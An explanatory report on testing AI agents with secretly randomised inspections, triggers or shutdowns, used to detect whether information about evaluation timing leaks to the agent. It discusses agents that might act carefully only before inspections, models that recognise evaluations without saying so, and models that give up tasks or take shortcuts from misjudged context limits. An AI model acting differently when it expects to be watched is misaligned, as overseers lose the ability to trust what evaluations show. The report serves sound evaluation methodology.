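# Randomly timed audits and triggers as a test for leaked cues in AI agents

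## What the test is for

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in steps, choosing actions and seeing their results. Evaluators can test an agent by making an event happen at a random time. The event may be an inspection of the agent's work, a shutdown, or a change in the agent's surroundings, such as an update to a price list. The draw is the random choice that fixes when the event happens. For instance, a program might pick step 63 before the agent starts. If the draw is fair, nothing the agent may legitimately know helps predict its outcome. So if the agent's behaviour shifts shortly before such events by more than luck would explain, either information about the timing reached the agent or the test has a fault.

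Definitions of "agent" vary. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools where the goal calls for them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened for autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with an environment and generality, rather than picking one definition. In practice, they required that a system could make at least three tool calls on its own. Duration matters most for a test of timing, because if a system answers one question and stops, the evaluator has nowhere to put an event. Staufer and colleagues use words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention, and this report uses "forecast" and "expect" in the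 same way.

### Why look at behaviour

An evaluation shows how an agent ordinarily behaves only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. An agent that could foresee inspections might keep careful books only just before each one, and the inspectors would never see the careless ones. Regulators have the same worry about firms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes unannounced, randomised spot checks among four ways of timing reviews of AI developers, and notes that unannounced on-site inspection is standard practice in nuclear safeguards and in the oversight of food and drug manufacturing. Surprise keeps the firm or agent from preparing, and random timing also lets the evaluator check whether the agent saw the inspection coming.

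The easy way to learn whether an agent has foreseen something is to ask it, or to read its written reasoning for remarks on the subject, but neither method is reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which tried both methods on two successive Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated, however, fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often. Asking is unreliable because the question introduces the idea, so the answer cannot show whether the model had recognised the test while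 doing the work.

Researchers also try to detect such recognition from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. To check these methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this recognition in its reasoning. They then tested whether three families of tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best tool in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and on one benchmark all of them scored near chance.

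*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems more encouraging. In all six open models it covers, simple readouts of the activations could detect that the model was under evaluation, with best scores above 0.7. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Detecting that a prompt belongs to a test is easier than detecting that the model took it for one, and in either case a score a little above 0.7 is weak evidence about any single run. The Donnelly experiment also provides little evidence about agents in the middle of a job, because on its two agentic benchmarks the trained model almost never produced the sign, even when told in the prompt that it was under evaluation.

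All of this work concerns whether a model recognises a test at all. A narrower question is whether an agent foresees when an inspection will happen. The agent's actions in the steps before the inspection are direct evidence on that question, regardless of what the agent writes or omits.

There is good reason to think that such expectations affect behaviour. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the company's account of adapting its coding agent to a new model, reports that the model began to summarise its progress and rush to finish tasks as it neared the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). It also did this with plenty of room left, taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete. Reminders in the prompt helped only when the engineers placed them at both the beginning and the end. Enabling a window of a million tokens (the word fragments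 in which text is measured) while capping actual use at 200,000 worked well. This is close to an experiment, because the behaviour changed when the apparent room grew, even though the cap kept the usable room small.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured the same tendency, which engineers call context anxiety. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in sizes that fitted well within the models' token limits. Some failures were wrong answers, but in others the model gave up because it expected the solution not to fit, even though it would have. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 5.1% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models overestimated the tokens required by about 24% when their output mentioned this concern and underestimated them by 19% when it did not.

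### A forecast or a stray signal

A change in behaviour before an event does not by itself show what caused the change. It may be anticipation, which comes from expecting the event, as when a bookkeeper who knows that the auditors visit every April tidies the files in March. It may also be cue-following, which is a reaction to a signal that happens to accompany the event, without any prediction of the event from how the world works. The standard example of cue-following is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed their posture as the taps approached the right number and relaxed it when the taps reached that number,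 and the horse stopped on that signal.

The horse's tapping looked like arithmetic, and an AI agent responding to a cue can similarly look as if it is tracking time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Agents told only the total time at the start closed 12 of 300 deals, while those also told the remaining time with every message closed 97. Poor bargaining skill does not explain the low figure, since the same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was a number of turns. An observer who saw only the second group might credit the agents with a sense of the approaching deadline, when much of the effect depended on the time stated in the messages. The comparison alone cannot show whether the agents tracked time poorly or, for example,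 lost focus on the deadline, although in a follow-up, repeating the total limit at every turn did not consistently bring the same benefit.

The experimenters put that clock reading there on purpose. Signals that nobody meant to send are harder for an evaluator to deal with. A leak is any path by which information about the draw reaches the agent before the event. For example, the program that picks step 63 might write the number to a file in a folder the agent can open, or a ledger program might respond a little more slowly from step 60 onward because the inspection software has begun to load. In the first case, the agent could read the file and expect the inspection. In the second, it might just recheck its work whenever the software slows down, without any notion of an inspection. Both count as leaks because the term refers to the path the information takes, whatever the agent makes of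 it.

### An agent that keeps accounts

Bookkeeping is a convenient example, partly because AI agents already do it. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on reconciling accounts, posting transactions and similar work for invented companies, each frozen at a month-end close. A step is one turn of the model, which can include reasoning and several calls to tools such as the accounting software, and a run can last up to 500 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the graders' criteria, so an agent doing this work has plenty of mistakes to find if it rechecks.

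For example, an agent might keep a small company's accounts in runs of at most 200 steps. Each step has a 2% chance of an inspection, which ends the run. At every step, the evaluator records whether the agent has rechecked its ledger in the last five steps.

About half of all runs have ended in an inspection by step 35, and the average run lasts 49 steps. Fewer than 2% reach the cap at step 200 without one (0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times is about 0.018). That low figure is useful because an agent can anticipate the cap and may hurry or tidy up as it approaches. Benchek and colleagues showed their models the steps and tokens remaining at every turn, and they report that a visible, finite budget pushes a model to commit to an answer.

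The evaluator also needs to know how often the agent ordinarily rechecks. If it rechecks at random at one step in ten, the answer will be "yes" about 41% of the time once a run is five steps old. A "rise" means that the share of yeses is higher just before inspections than at comparable moments with no inspection coming.

Suppose the 2% rule does not apply, and the inspector always arrives just after the agent closes the books for the month. The agent can see the date and how many entries are left to post, and it may have learned from its instructions or from earlier runs that an inspection follows closing. It could therefore predict the inspection without any trickery. When the 2% rule does apply, the date, the state of the books and the history of past inspections don't help the agent predict which step will be inspected next.

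If an agent rechecks its figures more often before month-end inspections, it may be predicting the inspections, or it may just be checking its figures at closing time, as accountants do. When inspections are timed at random, an increase too large to be explained by chance would mean that information about their timing had leaked to the agent or that the test was faulty.

A mistaken expectation does not undermine the second reading. If the agent wrongly expects inspectors at around step 50, it will recheck more at around that step in every run, including the many runs in which no inspection is near. Its rechecking at step 50 will therefore not differ between runs where an inspection is about to happen and runs that continue without one.

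The random version is a negative control, a condition in which the effect experimenters are looking for cannot occur, so an apparent effect indicates a fault. The idea comes from laboratory work, where, as *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes, experimenters leave out or neutralise the key ingredient of a treatment. If a result still appears, something else produced it. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) brought the term into epidemiology, and political scientists and economists use a similar method called a placebo test.

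Research on flu vaccination shows how the test works. Many studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die or enter hospital during the flu season than unvaccinated ones. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) examined the months outside the season in a cohort of 72,527 people aged 65 and over. A vaccine can't protect people from flu when none is circulating, so any difference between the groups in those months must have another cause. Investigators have found lower death rates among the vaccinated before the season starts, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit reflects who gets vaccinated. The randomly timed inspections of the bookkeeping agent serve the same purpose as the months without flu.

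Bots and colleagues, following Lipsitch and colleagues, give two conditions for a good negative control. The first is that the effect of interest must be impossible, which the random draw ensures. The second, which is easy to neglect, is that the control must be open to the same sources of error as the comparison it checks. For the accounts, both versions therefore need the same agent, the same ledger and the same inspection software, loading in the same way at the same distance from the inspection. Suppose the month-end inspections ran through the slow-loading program and the random ones through a separate, quicker script. The random version could then show no effect even though the month-end agent was reacting only to a slow ledger.

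## Why behaviour should not change before a random event

Randomly timed inspections can serve as a negative control only if a sound test would show no effect. The reason to expect none is a short probability argument, but its assumptions are easy to break by accident, and breaking one can produce the same pattern as a leak.

### The null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is the claim that is assumed to be true in a statistical test until the data count against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that if the event has not happened before step t, everything the agent did before step t is independent of whether the event happens at step t.

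To write this in symbols, let T be the step at which the event happens, and let H be the agent's history before step t, meaning everything it has seen and done so far. The null hypothesis is then

P(T = t | T ≥ t, H) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

at every at-risk step, which is a step at which the event could happen because it has not happened yet and the run is still going. The vertical bar means "given". The right-hand side is the hazard, the probability that the event happens at this step, given that it has not happened yet. For the bookkeeping agent the hazard is 2% at every step, but the argument works just as well if it varies. The left-hand side is the same probability for an observer who also has the agent's complete record. The two sides are equal when the record is no help.

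Suppose the evaluator collects 10,000 runs of the bookkeeping agent. About 5,000 will still be going at the start of step 35. If the agent rechecks at random at one step in ten, about 2,050 of those runs contain a recheck in the last five steps and 2,950 do not. Inspections at step 35 hit 2% of each group, or 41 and 59 runs. So 41% of the inspected runs contain a recent recheck, the same share as among all 5,000.

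With a leak, 70 of the 100 runs about to face an inspection might contain a recent recheck, while the rate among the other 4,900 stays at 41%. A run with a recent recheck would then have a 3.4% chance of an inspection at that step, compared with 1.0% for a run without one, so an observer could use the agent's behaviour to help predict a random number.

The equation follows from the way the test works. Let U stand for everything that shapes the agent's work before the event arrives: its instructions, the ledger, the replies from its tools and the random choices that a language model makes in picking its words. Until the event happens, U fully determines the history, so H = f(U), where f is whatever process turns those inputs into work. If the draw is independent of U, then for any particular history x,

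P(T = t and f(U) = x) = P(T = t) × P(f(U) = x)

P(T ≥ t and f(U) = x) = P(T ≥ t) × P(f(U) = x)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the chance of an event at step t in a run with history x. The factor P(f(U) = x) cancels, which leaves the hazard, P(T = t) / P(T ≥ t). Some agents finish before any event, but U also determines whether they do, so the result still holds for the runs that are still running at step t.

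The argument does not depend on how capable the agent is, because f can be any process that does not take T as an input. If the agent can open a file that contains the drawn step, the history becomes f(U, T) and the cancellation fails.

### How the argument can fail without a leak

Even when the draw stays perfectly secret, four other conditions have to hold.

The draw must be independent of the task. Suppose the evaluator sets a 2% hazard for small companies' ledgers and 5% for large ones. If large ledgers also give the agent more to recheck, rechecking will be more common before inspections even though the agent knows nothing about them. A less obvious dependence arises when a program uses the same random seed (the starting number for a random number generator) to create the ledger and to pick the inspection step. *Dynamically Assigned Treatments* (Abbring and van den Berg, 2002) describes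 the equivalent problem for unemployed people who may enter a training course. The people most likely to enter tend to do so early, so those who start late are not typical of everyone who lost a job.

The agent must also be unable to hasten or delay the event. An inspection that starts when the agent posts its fiftieth entry fails this requirement, and one set for a random clock time can fail it too. Suppose an ordinary step takes one minute, a recheck takes three, and the agent rechecks at one step in ten. Rechecks then take up 3 of every 12 minutes, so an inspection at a random minute has a 25% chance of falling during a recheck, although only 10% of steps are rechecks. Inspecting at a random step instead of a random minute avoids this.

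Evaluators often discard runs that went wrong, which is harmless only if the reason they went wrong has nothing to do with the event. Suppose the inspection software sometimes crashes when the agent has recently rechecked the ledger, because the file is still locked. If 20 of the 41 inspected runs with a recent recheck crash at step 35 and the evaluator discards them, 21 of the remaining 80 runs (26%) contain a recheck, against 41% elsewhere. The agent would then appear to recheck less often before inspections. Keeping only the runs that ended in an inspection is also a mistake. An agent that works fast often finishes before any inspection, so its runs stay in the data only when the inspection came early, and fast work would seem to predict early inspections.

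The last condition is that the log records the correct times. If the software opens the ledger at step 60 but does not log the inspection until it files its report at step 63, the agent's ordinary reaction during those three steps will appear to come before the inspection.

Similar faults affect negative controls in medicine. *Negative Controls: Concepts and Caveats* points out that a spurious association can come from subject selection, measurement error or missing data, and that biases in opposite directions can hide each other. That could happen here, since late logging may add apparent rechecking before inspections while discarded crashes remove it. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to list the likely sources of bias, and the direction of each, before running the analysis.

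### Knowing the rate and knowing the time

This holds even if the agent knows that inspections happen. Its instructions could state the 2% rule. An agent that knows the rule might recheck at one step in five instead of one in ten, and about 67% of all five-step stretches would then contain a recheck. That percentage would be the same before inspections as elsewhere, because the agent expects inspections at some point but does not know when the next one will come. Behaviour violates the null hypothesis only if it tracks the realised time, which is the particular step that the draw picked.

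Abbring and van den Berg make the same distinction for people. Suppose unemployed workers know that officials cut benefits for a certain share of claimants. They may look harder for a job from the first day, which economists call an ex ante effect of the policy. A worker who learns the date of a coming cut and speeds up their search because of it is anticipating the realised outcome. Their "no anticipation" assumption rules out this second response by requiring that behaviour before the treatment, here the cut, not depend on when the treatment will arrive.

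For a company that runs AI agents, a general rise in care may well matter more than any leak, since that rise is how inspections deter carelessness. Measuring it requires a different comparison, between runs with frequent inspections and runs with few or none.

The evaluator has to separate comparisons between hazard rates from comparisons between inspected and uninspected runs. Suppose the hazard of inspection at each step is 2% in some runs and 10% in others, and the agent knows which rate applies. It rechecks at one step in ten under the low rate and one step in five under the high rate. At a step that 1,000 runs of each kind have reached, 20 low-rate runs and 100 high-rate runs face an inspection. When the two kinds are pooled, about 63% of the inspected runs contain a recent recheck, against 53% of the others. This gap arises without any leak, and it disappears when the evaluator compares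 only runs with the same rate.

### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use similar reasoning when they cannot randomise. When they compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people outside the flu season, they use what Lipsitch and colleagues call a negative control outcome, an outcome that the exposure under study cannot affect.

*Spotlight influenza*, a study of elderly people in Finland covering the 2012/13 to 2019/20 seasons, used off-season hospital stays to check whether its statistical adjustments adequately controlled for confounding. Confounding mixes the effect being studied with the effect of another cause, such as the better health of people who get vaccinated. The study considered leftover confounding unlikely if the adjusted 95% confidence interval for the off-season comparison included "no difference". This rule would be lenient for a small study, where the interval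 may be wide enough to include "no difference" even when confounding is serious, but it is more reasonable for research using population registers.

A negative control exposure is an exposure that cannot affect the outcome. Future events are natural candidates, because a cause has to come before its effect. Flanders, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *A Method for Detection of Residual Confounding*, applied this to ozone and emergency visits for asthma in Atlanta. The usual analysis relates each day's visits to the previous day's ozone, adjusting for weather, season and day of the week. Flanders and colleagues added the next day's ozone, which cannot have caused the visits. If it is still associated with them after the adjustments, the analysis has probably missed something, perhaps a spell of weather that lasts several days and affects both ozone and visits.

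They tried the check on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. In the simulations where ozone had no effect on asthma, the check raised a false alarm in 5% of cases when the analysis was correct, as it should at the usual threshold. Its success in catching errors varied widely:

| Error in the analysis | Simulations in which the check flagged a problem |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
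| Day of the week left out | 77% |
| Time trend and month left out | 100% |
| Maximum temperature left out | 14% |
| Random error added to the ozone measurements | 6% |

Flanders and colleagues observe that the check tended to be weakest where the confounding was small, but their own figures include an exception. Leaving out maximum temperature created a false ozone effect of about 1.1% more visits for each additional 25 parts per billion, while leaving out the day of the week created one of about 0.7%. The check detected the temperature error far less often, even though it was larger. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence unless the check is sensitive to the particular fault present.

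The ozone check also fails if the outcome can affect the later exposure. Flanders and colleagues give the example of officials who limit traffic after a surge in asthma visits. Visits would then be associated with the next day's ozone even without confounding, just as rechecks would be associated with inspections if the agent could cause inspections.

Researchers still use the method. *Integrating causal inference and machine learning to quantify climate-malaria relationships*, a 2026 study of Colombian municipalities, found that rainfall and temperature were significantly associated with malaria in the previous month in every version of its analysis. The study treats this as a sign that some confounding remains in its estimates.

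### Future teachers and past gains

The best-known case in economics is Jesse Rothstein's 2010 test of several value-added models, which use gains in pupils' test scores to estimate how much each teacher contributes to learning. The estimates can mislead if schools sort pupils into classes in ways the models do not account for. Using data from North Carolina, Rothstein estimated the "effect" of fifth-grade teachers on the gains their pupils had made in fourth grade. The true effect has to be zero, because the pupils made those gains before entering the fifth-grade teachers' classrooms.

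The models produced large effects anyway. Pupils' gains in fourth grade, before they entered their fifth-grade classrooms, varied across those classrooms nearly as much as their gains in fifth grade did.

This happened because schools had not assigned pupils to classes at random. In the terms of the derivation, T (the pupil's next teacher) was not independent of U (which includes the pupil's record). This matters for judging teachers because pupils' scores tend to return quickly to their usual level. According to Rothstein, a pupil whose fourth-grade gain is one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average tends to fall back by about 0.4 standard deviations in fifth grade. If a teacher receives a class whose fourth-grade gains averaged half a standard deviation above the norm, the class can be expected to gain about 0.2 standard deviations less than usual, however good the teaching.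 A model based only on gains would attribute that shortfall to the teacher.

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"*, agree that the test shows that schools match pupils to teachers, but they dispute that this means the models' estimates of what current teachers achieve are biased. If schools sort pupils by last year's scores and the model adjusts for those scores, the sorting can make the model fail the test without biasing the estimates.

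That objection also applies to tests of AI agents. A rise in rechecking before random inspections would show that behaviour and timing are linked, but not how much the link distorts other results, such as an estimate of the agent's error rate. A leak that reaches the agent in one run out of a hundred may hardly affect that estimate.

### When people can see the event coming

It is implausible that the fourth-graders foresaw who their next teacher would be and studied accordingly. In settings where people can plausibly foresee an event, economists may treat a change in behaviour before it as a real response to it.

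*Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) examines American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. The caps reduce what doctors risk in malpractice cases, and the supply of doctors rose well before states adopted them. Doctors may have anticipated the caps, since newspapers had discussed the reforms years ahead and doctors had economic reasons to act early. The conventional diagnosis is instead that states adopted caps in response to the change in supply, or for reasons connected with it. Malani and Reif argue that anticipation is a reasonable diagnosis when people look ahead, can get information about the coming change and gain by acting before it.

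The results depend considerably on which explanation is chosen. A model that ignored anticipation gave an estimate of 1.1% more doctors as a result of the caps. Models that allowed for anticipation gave estimates of 1.5% to 2.6% more after adoption, plus 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before. Malani and Reif acknowledge that they do not offer a test that sharply separates the two explanations.

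A secret random draw rules out both explanations. The agent's behaviour cannot have caused the inspection, because nothing the agent does affects the draw. The agent may look ahead, and it may gain by tidying its ledger early, but it cannot legitimately foresee the time of the inspection, because it has no equivalent of the newspaper reports to read.

The draw has to be secret as well as random. *Social Experiments and Instrumental Variables with Duration Outcomes* (Abbring and van den Berg, 2004) considers experiments that assign people to a programme at random but start the programme later. Participants who know their assignment may change their behaviour, so the groups can start to differ before the programme begins.

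Without a known random draw, observational data often cannot show whether people anticipated an event. Abbring and Van Den Berg (2003) prove in *The Nonparametric Identification of Treatment Effects in Duration Models* that no pattern in such data can refute the assumptions of random assignment and no anticipation together. Part of the difficulty is that when an unemployed person finds a job before a training course begins, researchers never learn when the course would have started. An evaluator who draws the inspection step in advance can record it for every run, including runs that finish before that step, and then check whether the agent's earlier behaviour was related to it.

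## Choosing the distribution of event times

The null hypothesis holds for inspection times drawn secretly from any distribution, but the choice of distribution still matters in practice. An agent that knows the distribution, or has learned it from earlier runs, can often tell that an inspection is becoming more likely. It may then recheck its ledger more often as the run goes on, and a careless analysis could mistake this for a leak.

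The hazard measures how much an agent can work out in this way. With T again standing for the step at which the event happens, the hazard at step k is

h(k) = P(T = k) / P(T ≥ k)

### The hazard under four schedules

Suppose an audit always happens at step 50. The hazard is zero for the first 49 steps and 100% at step 50, so an agent that can count its steps can time its good behavior to the audit. The evaluator also has no comparison group, because every run that reaches step 50 is audited there.

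A uniform draw gives each of 100 steps the same chance, but the event becomes more predictable the longer it has not happened. P(T = k) is 1/100, and P(T ≥ k) is (101 − k)/100 because 101 − k steps remain, counting step k. The hazard is therefore 1/(101 − k), which is 1% at step 1, 2% at step 51, 10% at step 91 and 100% at step 100. Coull (2009), in *Neural Substrates of Mounting Temporal Expectation*, compares a rising hazard to waiting on hold for an operator, where the caller doodles at first and then listens harder as the wait goes on. An agent that has reached step 91 without an inspection has an equally good reason to expect one.

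Auditors often work to a quota instead. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate firms that report to an auditor over 12 rounds. Under one policy, the auditor checks 4 rounds picked at random. The hazard in any round is the number of audits left divided by the number of rounds left, so it starts at 4/12, or 33%, and then depends on past audits. In 14% of draws, all four audits fall in the first eight rounds, and a firm that has kept count knows that the last four rounds won't be audited. If only one audit happens in the first nine rounds, the firm knows that the auditor will check all of the last three. Keeping count always reveals whether the last round will be audited, and on average it reveals this for about two of the twelve rounds. The simulated firms either knew the whole schedule or ignored past audits,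 so the results do not show how much a firm could gain by counting.

The auditor could instead give every round an independent one-in-three chance of an audit. Counting past audits would then not help the agent predict the next one, but the workload would vary. Exactly four audits would occur in only 24% of cases, none at all in 0.8%, and eight or more in 1.9%. An auditor with a fixed number of staff may reasonably prefer the quota and accept that the last rounds are a poor test of foresight.

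The 2% rule for the bookkeeping agent works like these independent audits. The inspection happens at step k if the agent gets through k − 1 steps without one and is inspected on the next, so P(T = k) = 0.98^(k−1) × 0.02. Dividing by P(T ≥ k) = 0.98^(k−1) gives a hazard of 0.02 at every step.

### Memoryless timing

Timing with a constant hazard is memoryless, which means that the time already waited says nothing about the time left. The proof is short. If the hazard is p, the chance of waiting more than n steps is (1 − p)^n. For an agent that has already waited m steps, the chance of waiting more than n further steps is

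P(T > m + n | T > m) = (1 − p)^(m+n) / (1 − p)^m = (1 − p)^n

which is the same as for an agent that has just started. Mathematicians call this distribution of waiting times the geometric distribution. Its counterpart in continuous time is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of waiting longer than t is e^(−λt) for a constant rate λ.

A constant hazard also keeps the evaluator from mistaking a change in the agent's behavior over a run for a leak. Suppose the agent rechecks at one step in ten up to step 50 and one step in five after that, perhaps because the ledger gets messier. About 41% of early steps and 67% of later ones then have a recheck in the previous five steps. With a uniform draw over 100 steps, half of all inspections come after step 50, but only 25% of uninspected steps do, because many runs have ended by then. If the evaluator pools all the steps, about 54% of inspections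 follow a recent recheck, compared with 47% of uninspected steps. This gap looks like a leak even though the agent has no cue about when the inspection will come.

Under the 2% rule, the expected ratio of inspected to uninspected steps is 2 to 98 at every point in the run. About 35% of each group comes after step 50, and both figures are about 50%. An evaluator who uses a uniform draw can remove the false gap by comparing runs at the same step, but a constant hazard avoids the gap, apart from chance imbalances.

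The agent's own expectations stay constant only if it also knows the rate. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that this run follows the 2% rule and an even chance that it has no inspections at all. Its best estimate of the hazard is 1% at the start. After 50 steps without an inspection, the chance that the rule applies has dropped to about 27%, and the estimate to about 0.5%. The agent could therefore rationally relax as the run goes on. Stating the rule in its instructions prevents this, but also tells the agent that inspections happen.

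No run can last forever, so the geometric distribution needs a cap. In the bookkeeping example, if the draw is above 200, the run ends at step 200 without an inspection. The hazard stays at 2% through step 200, because the cap changes neither the chance of drawing step k nor the chance of drawing step k or later. About 1.8% of runs that don't stop early for another reason end with no inspection.

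These empty runs keep the agent from being sure that an inspection is still to come. Discarding any draw above 200 and drawing again would give every run an inspection, but the hazard would climb to 3.1% at step 151, 10.9% at step 191 and 100% at step 200. Forcing an inspection at the cap is just as bad, since the hazard jumps from 2% to 100% at the last step.

### Waiting for a signal

Psychologists have long studied how hazard affects behaviour by asking people to wait for a signal. A typical trial starts with a warning, such as a short tone. After a delay the signal appears, and the person responds as fast as possible. Quick responses show that the person was ready.

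*When specific action biases me*, citing Niemi and Näätänen's 1981 review, reports that when the delay before a signal is the same on every trial in a block, people usually respond faster after short delays than after long ones. When the delay varies from trial to trial, the pattern reverses. The reversal is surprising at first, because people judge long intervals less precisely. The usual explanation is the hazard, which is the chance that the signal comes at the next possible moment, given that it hasn't come yet. In *Outlines of a multiple trace theory of temporal preparation*, Los, Kruijne and Meeter (2014) calculate that for four equally likely delays, the hazard is 1/4 at the first possible moment, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. People get readier as it rises.

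*The effects of brief variable foreperiods on simple reaction time* (1989) used five delays between 300 and 700 milliseconds. If the signal always comes and the delays are equally likely, the hazard rises from 20% at the first delay to 100% at the last. If a tenth of trials have no signal, it rises only from 18% to 64%. As the delay increased, reaction times fell in a straight line when the signal always came and along a curve when it sometimes did not, which fits the idea that people respond to the momentary probability of the signal. Trials without a signal serve the same purpose as runs that reach the cap without an inspection.

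In *A representation of the hazard rate of elapsed time* (2005), Janssen and Shadlen looked for the hazard rate in the brain. Two rhesus monkeys kept their eyes on a spot and earned a reward for looking quickly at a target once the spot dimmed. In some blocks of trials, the spot dimmed between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the target appeared. In others, it dimmed either early or late, but never between 0.75 and 1.75 seconds. The experimenters switched schedules every 200 to 300 trials without notice.

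Under the early-or-late schedule, one monkey took an average of 268 milliseconds to respond around the early period and 237 around the late one. The other took 295 and 259. Janssen and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region that helps plan eye movements. Average firing rose towards the early period, fell when no signal could come, and rose again towards the late period. This pattern was much weaker under the other schedule, although the monkeys were looking at the same display. The firing matched the hazard best when they blurred the hazard to allow for the monkeys' imprecise sense of time, with an error of about 26% of the time elapsed.

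One monkey's reaction times changed within 30 trials of a switch in schedule, so it must have learned the schedules from experience. An AI agent that keeps notes between runs, or that has trained on many runs with the same schedule, might also learn its schedule.

Constant hazard should make these effects disappear, and it largely does. Los and colleagues report roughly flat reaction times under exponential delays. In their review *What is prepared in temporal preparation?*, Bausenhart and Ulrich (2026) conclude that such schedules can strongly reduce or even abolish the usual speeding-up.

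Some recent results conflict with this. Grabenhorst, Michalareas and colleagues (2019) tested 24 people with visual, auditory or tactile signals in *The anticipation of events in time*, and found that reaction times still changed over the wait under an exponential schedule. People were quickest at the short delays, which were the most common, and slower at the rare long ones. They seemed to follow the probability density, which is how often each delay occurs overall, without adjusting for the shorter delays that had already passed. Grabenhorst, Poeppel and Michalareas (2026) repeated the comparison with 13 people and three ranges of delay in *The anticipation of imminent events is time-scale invariant*. For visual signals, a model based on density explained about 90% of the variation in average reaction times, and one based on hazard explained about 31%. *Neural signatures of temporal anticipation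 in human cortex represent event probability density* reports a similar result for brain activity.

The hazard in these experiments may not have been quite constant. The 2019 and 2026 studies both cut the exponential distribution off at a maximum delay and gave no signal in about 9% of trials, which keeps the hazard constant only if the cut-off removed the same share of delays. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that memoryless timing will produce level behaviour. The schedule gives the agent no rational reason to expect an inspection more at one step than another, but the agent may not respond rationally.

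People also carry expectations over from one trial to the next. Los and colleagues point out that people respond more slowly after a short delay if the previous delay was long, which the hazard cannot explain because it is the same on every trial. They propose that each trial leaves a memory trace that affects readiness on later ones. An AI agent that remembers the last inspection came at step 80 may likewise grow careful around step 80 in the next run. Because the evaluator draws new inspection times for each run, this habit will match them only by chance.

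### Thinking that an event is due

*CogBias* (2026) defines the gambler's fallacy, a common mistake about random events, as expecting a reversal after a streak. An agent that makes this mistake will think an inspection is due after 80 steps without one, although the chance of an inspection at the next step is still 2%.

The evidence on whether language models commit this fallacy is mixed and mostly old. *CogBias* cites work from 2023 in which GPT models showed it when predicting sequences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models ten questions on beliefs and probability, including one about this fallacy, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to only two. This suggests that the mistake becomes rarer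 as models improve, and models have improved a great deal since 2024, when the newest of these came out.

However, answering a textbook question correctly is easier than acting on the answer. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines, and after a losing streak some described the recent results as "hot" or "cold", reading a pattern into independent outcomes. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked models to simulate 20 coin flips. A fair coin switches between heads and tails an average of 3.5 times in eight flips, but most models switched about five times, even at settings that make their output more random. People also switch too often, about 60% of the time compared with 50% for a fair coin. Producing a random sequence is a different task from predicting one, so the coin-flip results are only indirect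 evidence about what an agent expects.

None of these experiments had an agent wait for an event in the middle of a long job. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to assume that some agents will act as if an inspection becomes more likely the longer they go without one. Such an agent would recheck more and more often during a quiet run, like the agent with the messy ledger. Under the 2% rule, this would not look like a leak, for the same reason that mistakenly expecting inspectors at step 50 would not.

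### The costs of a constant hazard

Memoryless timing produces many early events. Under the 2% rule, the most likely step for an inspection is step 1, and 18% of runs have one within the first ten steps. Early events are awkward because the evaluator measures behaviour in a pre-event window, the fixed number of steps before an event. With a five-step window, an inspection at step 3 leaves too few steps to measure, and 9.6% of runs have an inspection in the first five steps.

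The 2% rule also produces some very long waits. A wait drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 steps averages 50.5 steps and never exceeds 100. The 2% rule has nearly the same average before the cap, but 13% of its waits exceed 100 steps. If each step costs money, the evaluator has to budget for the long waits.

When inspections repeat within a run, 9.6% of the gaps between them last five steps or fewer. In those cases, the pre-event window for the later inspection includes the earlier one, so an agent still fixing errors found in the earlier inspection may appear to be preparing for the later one.

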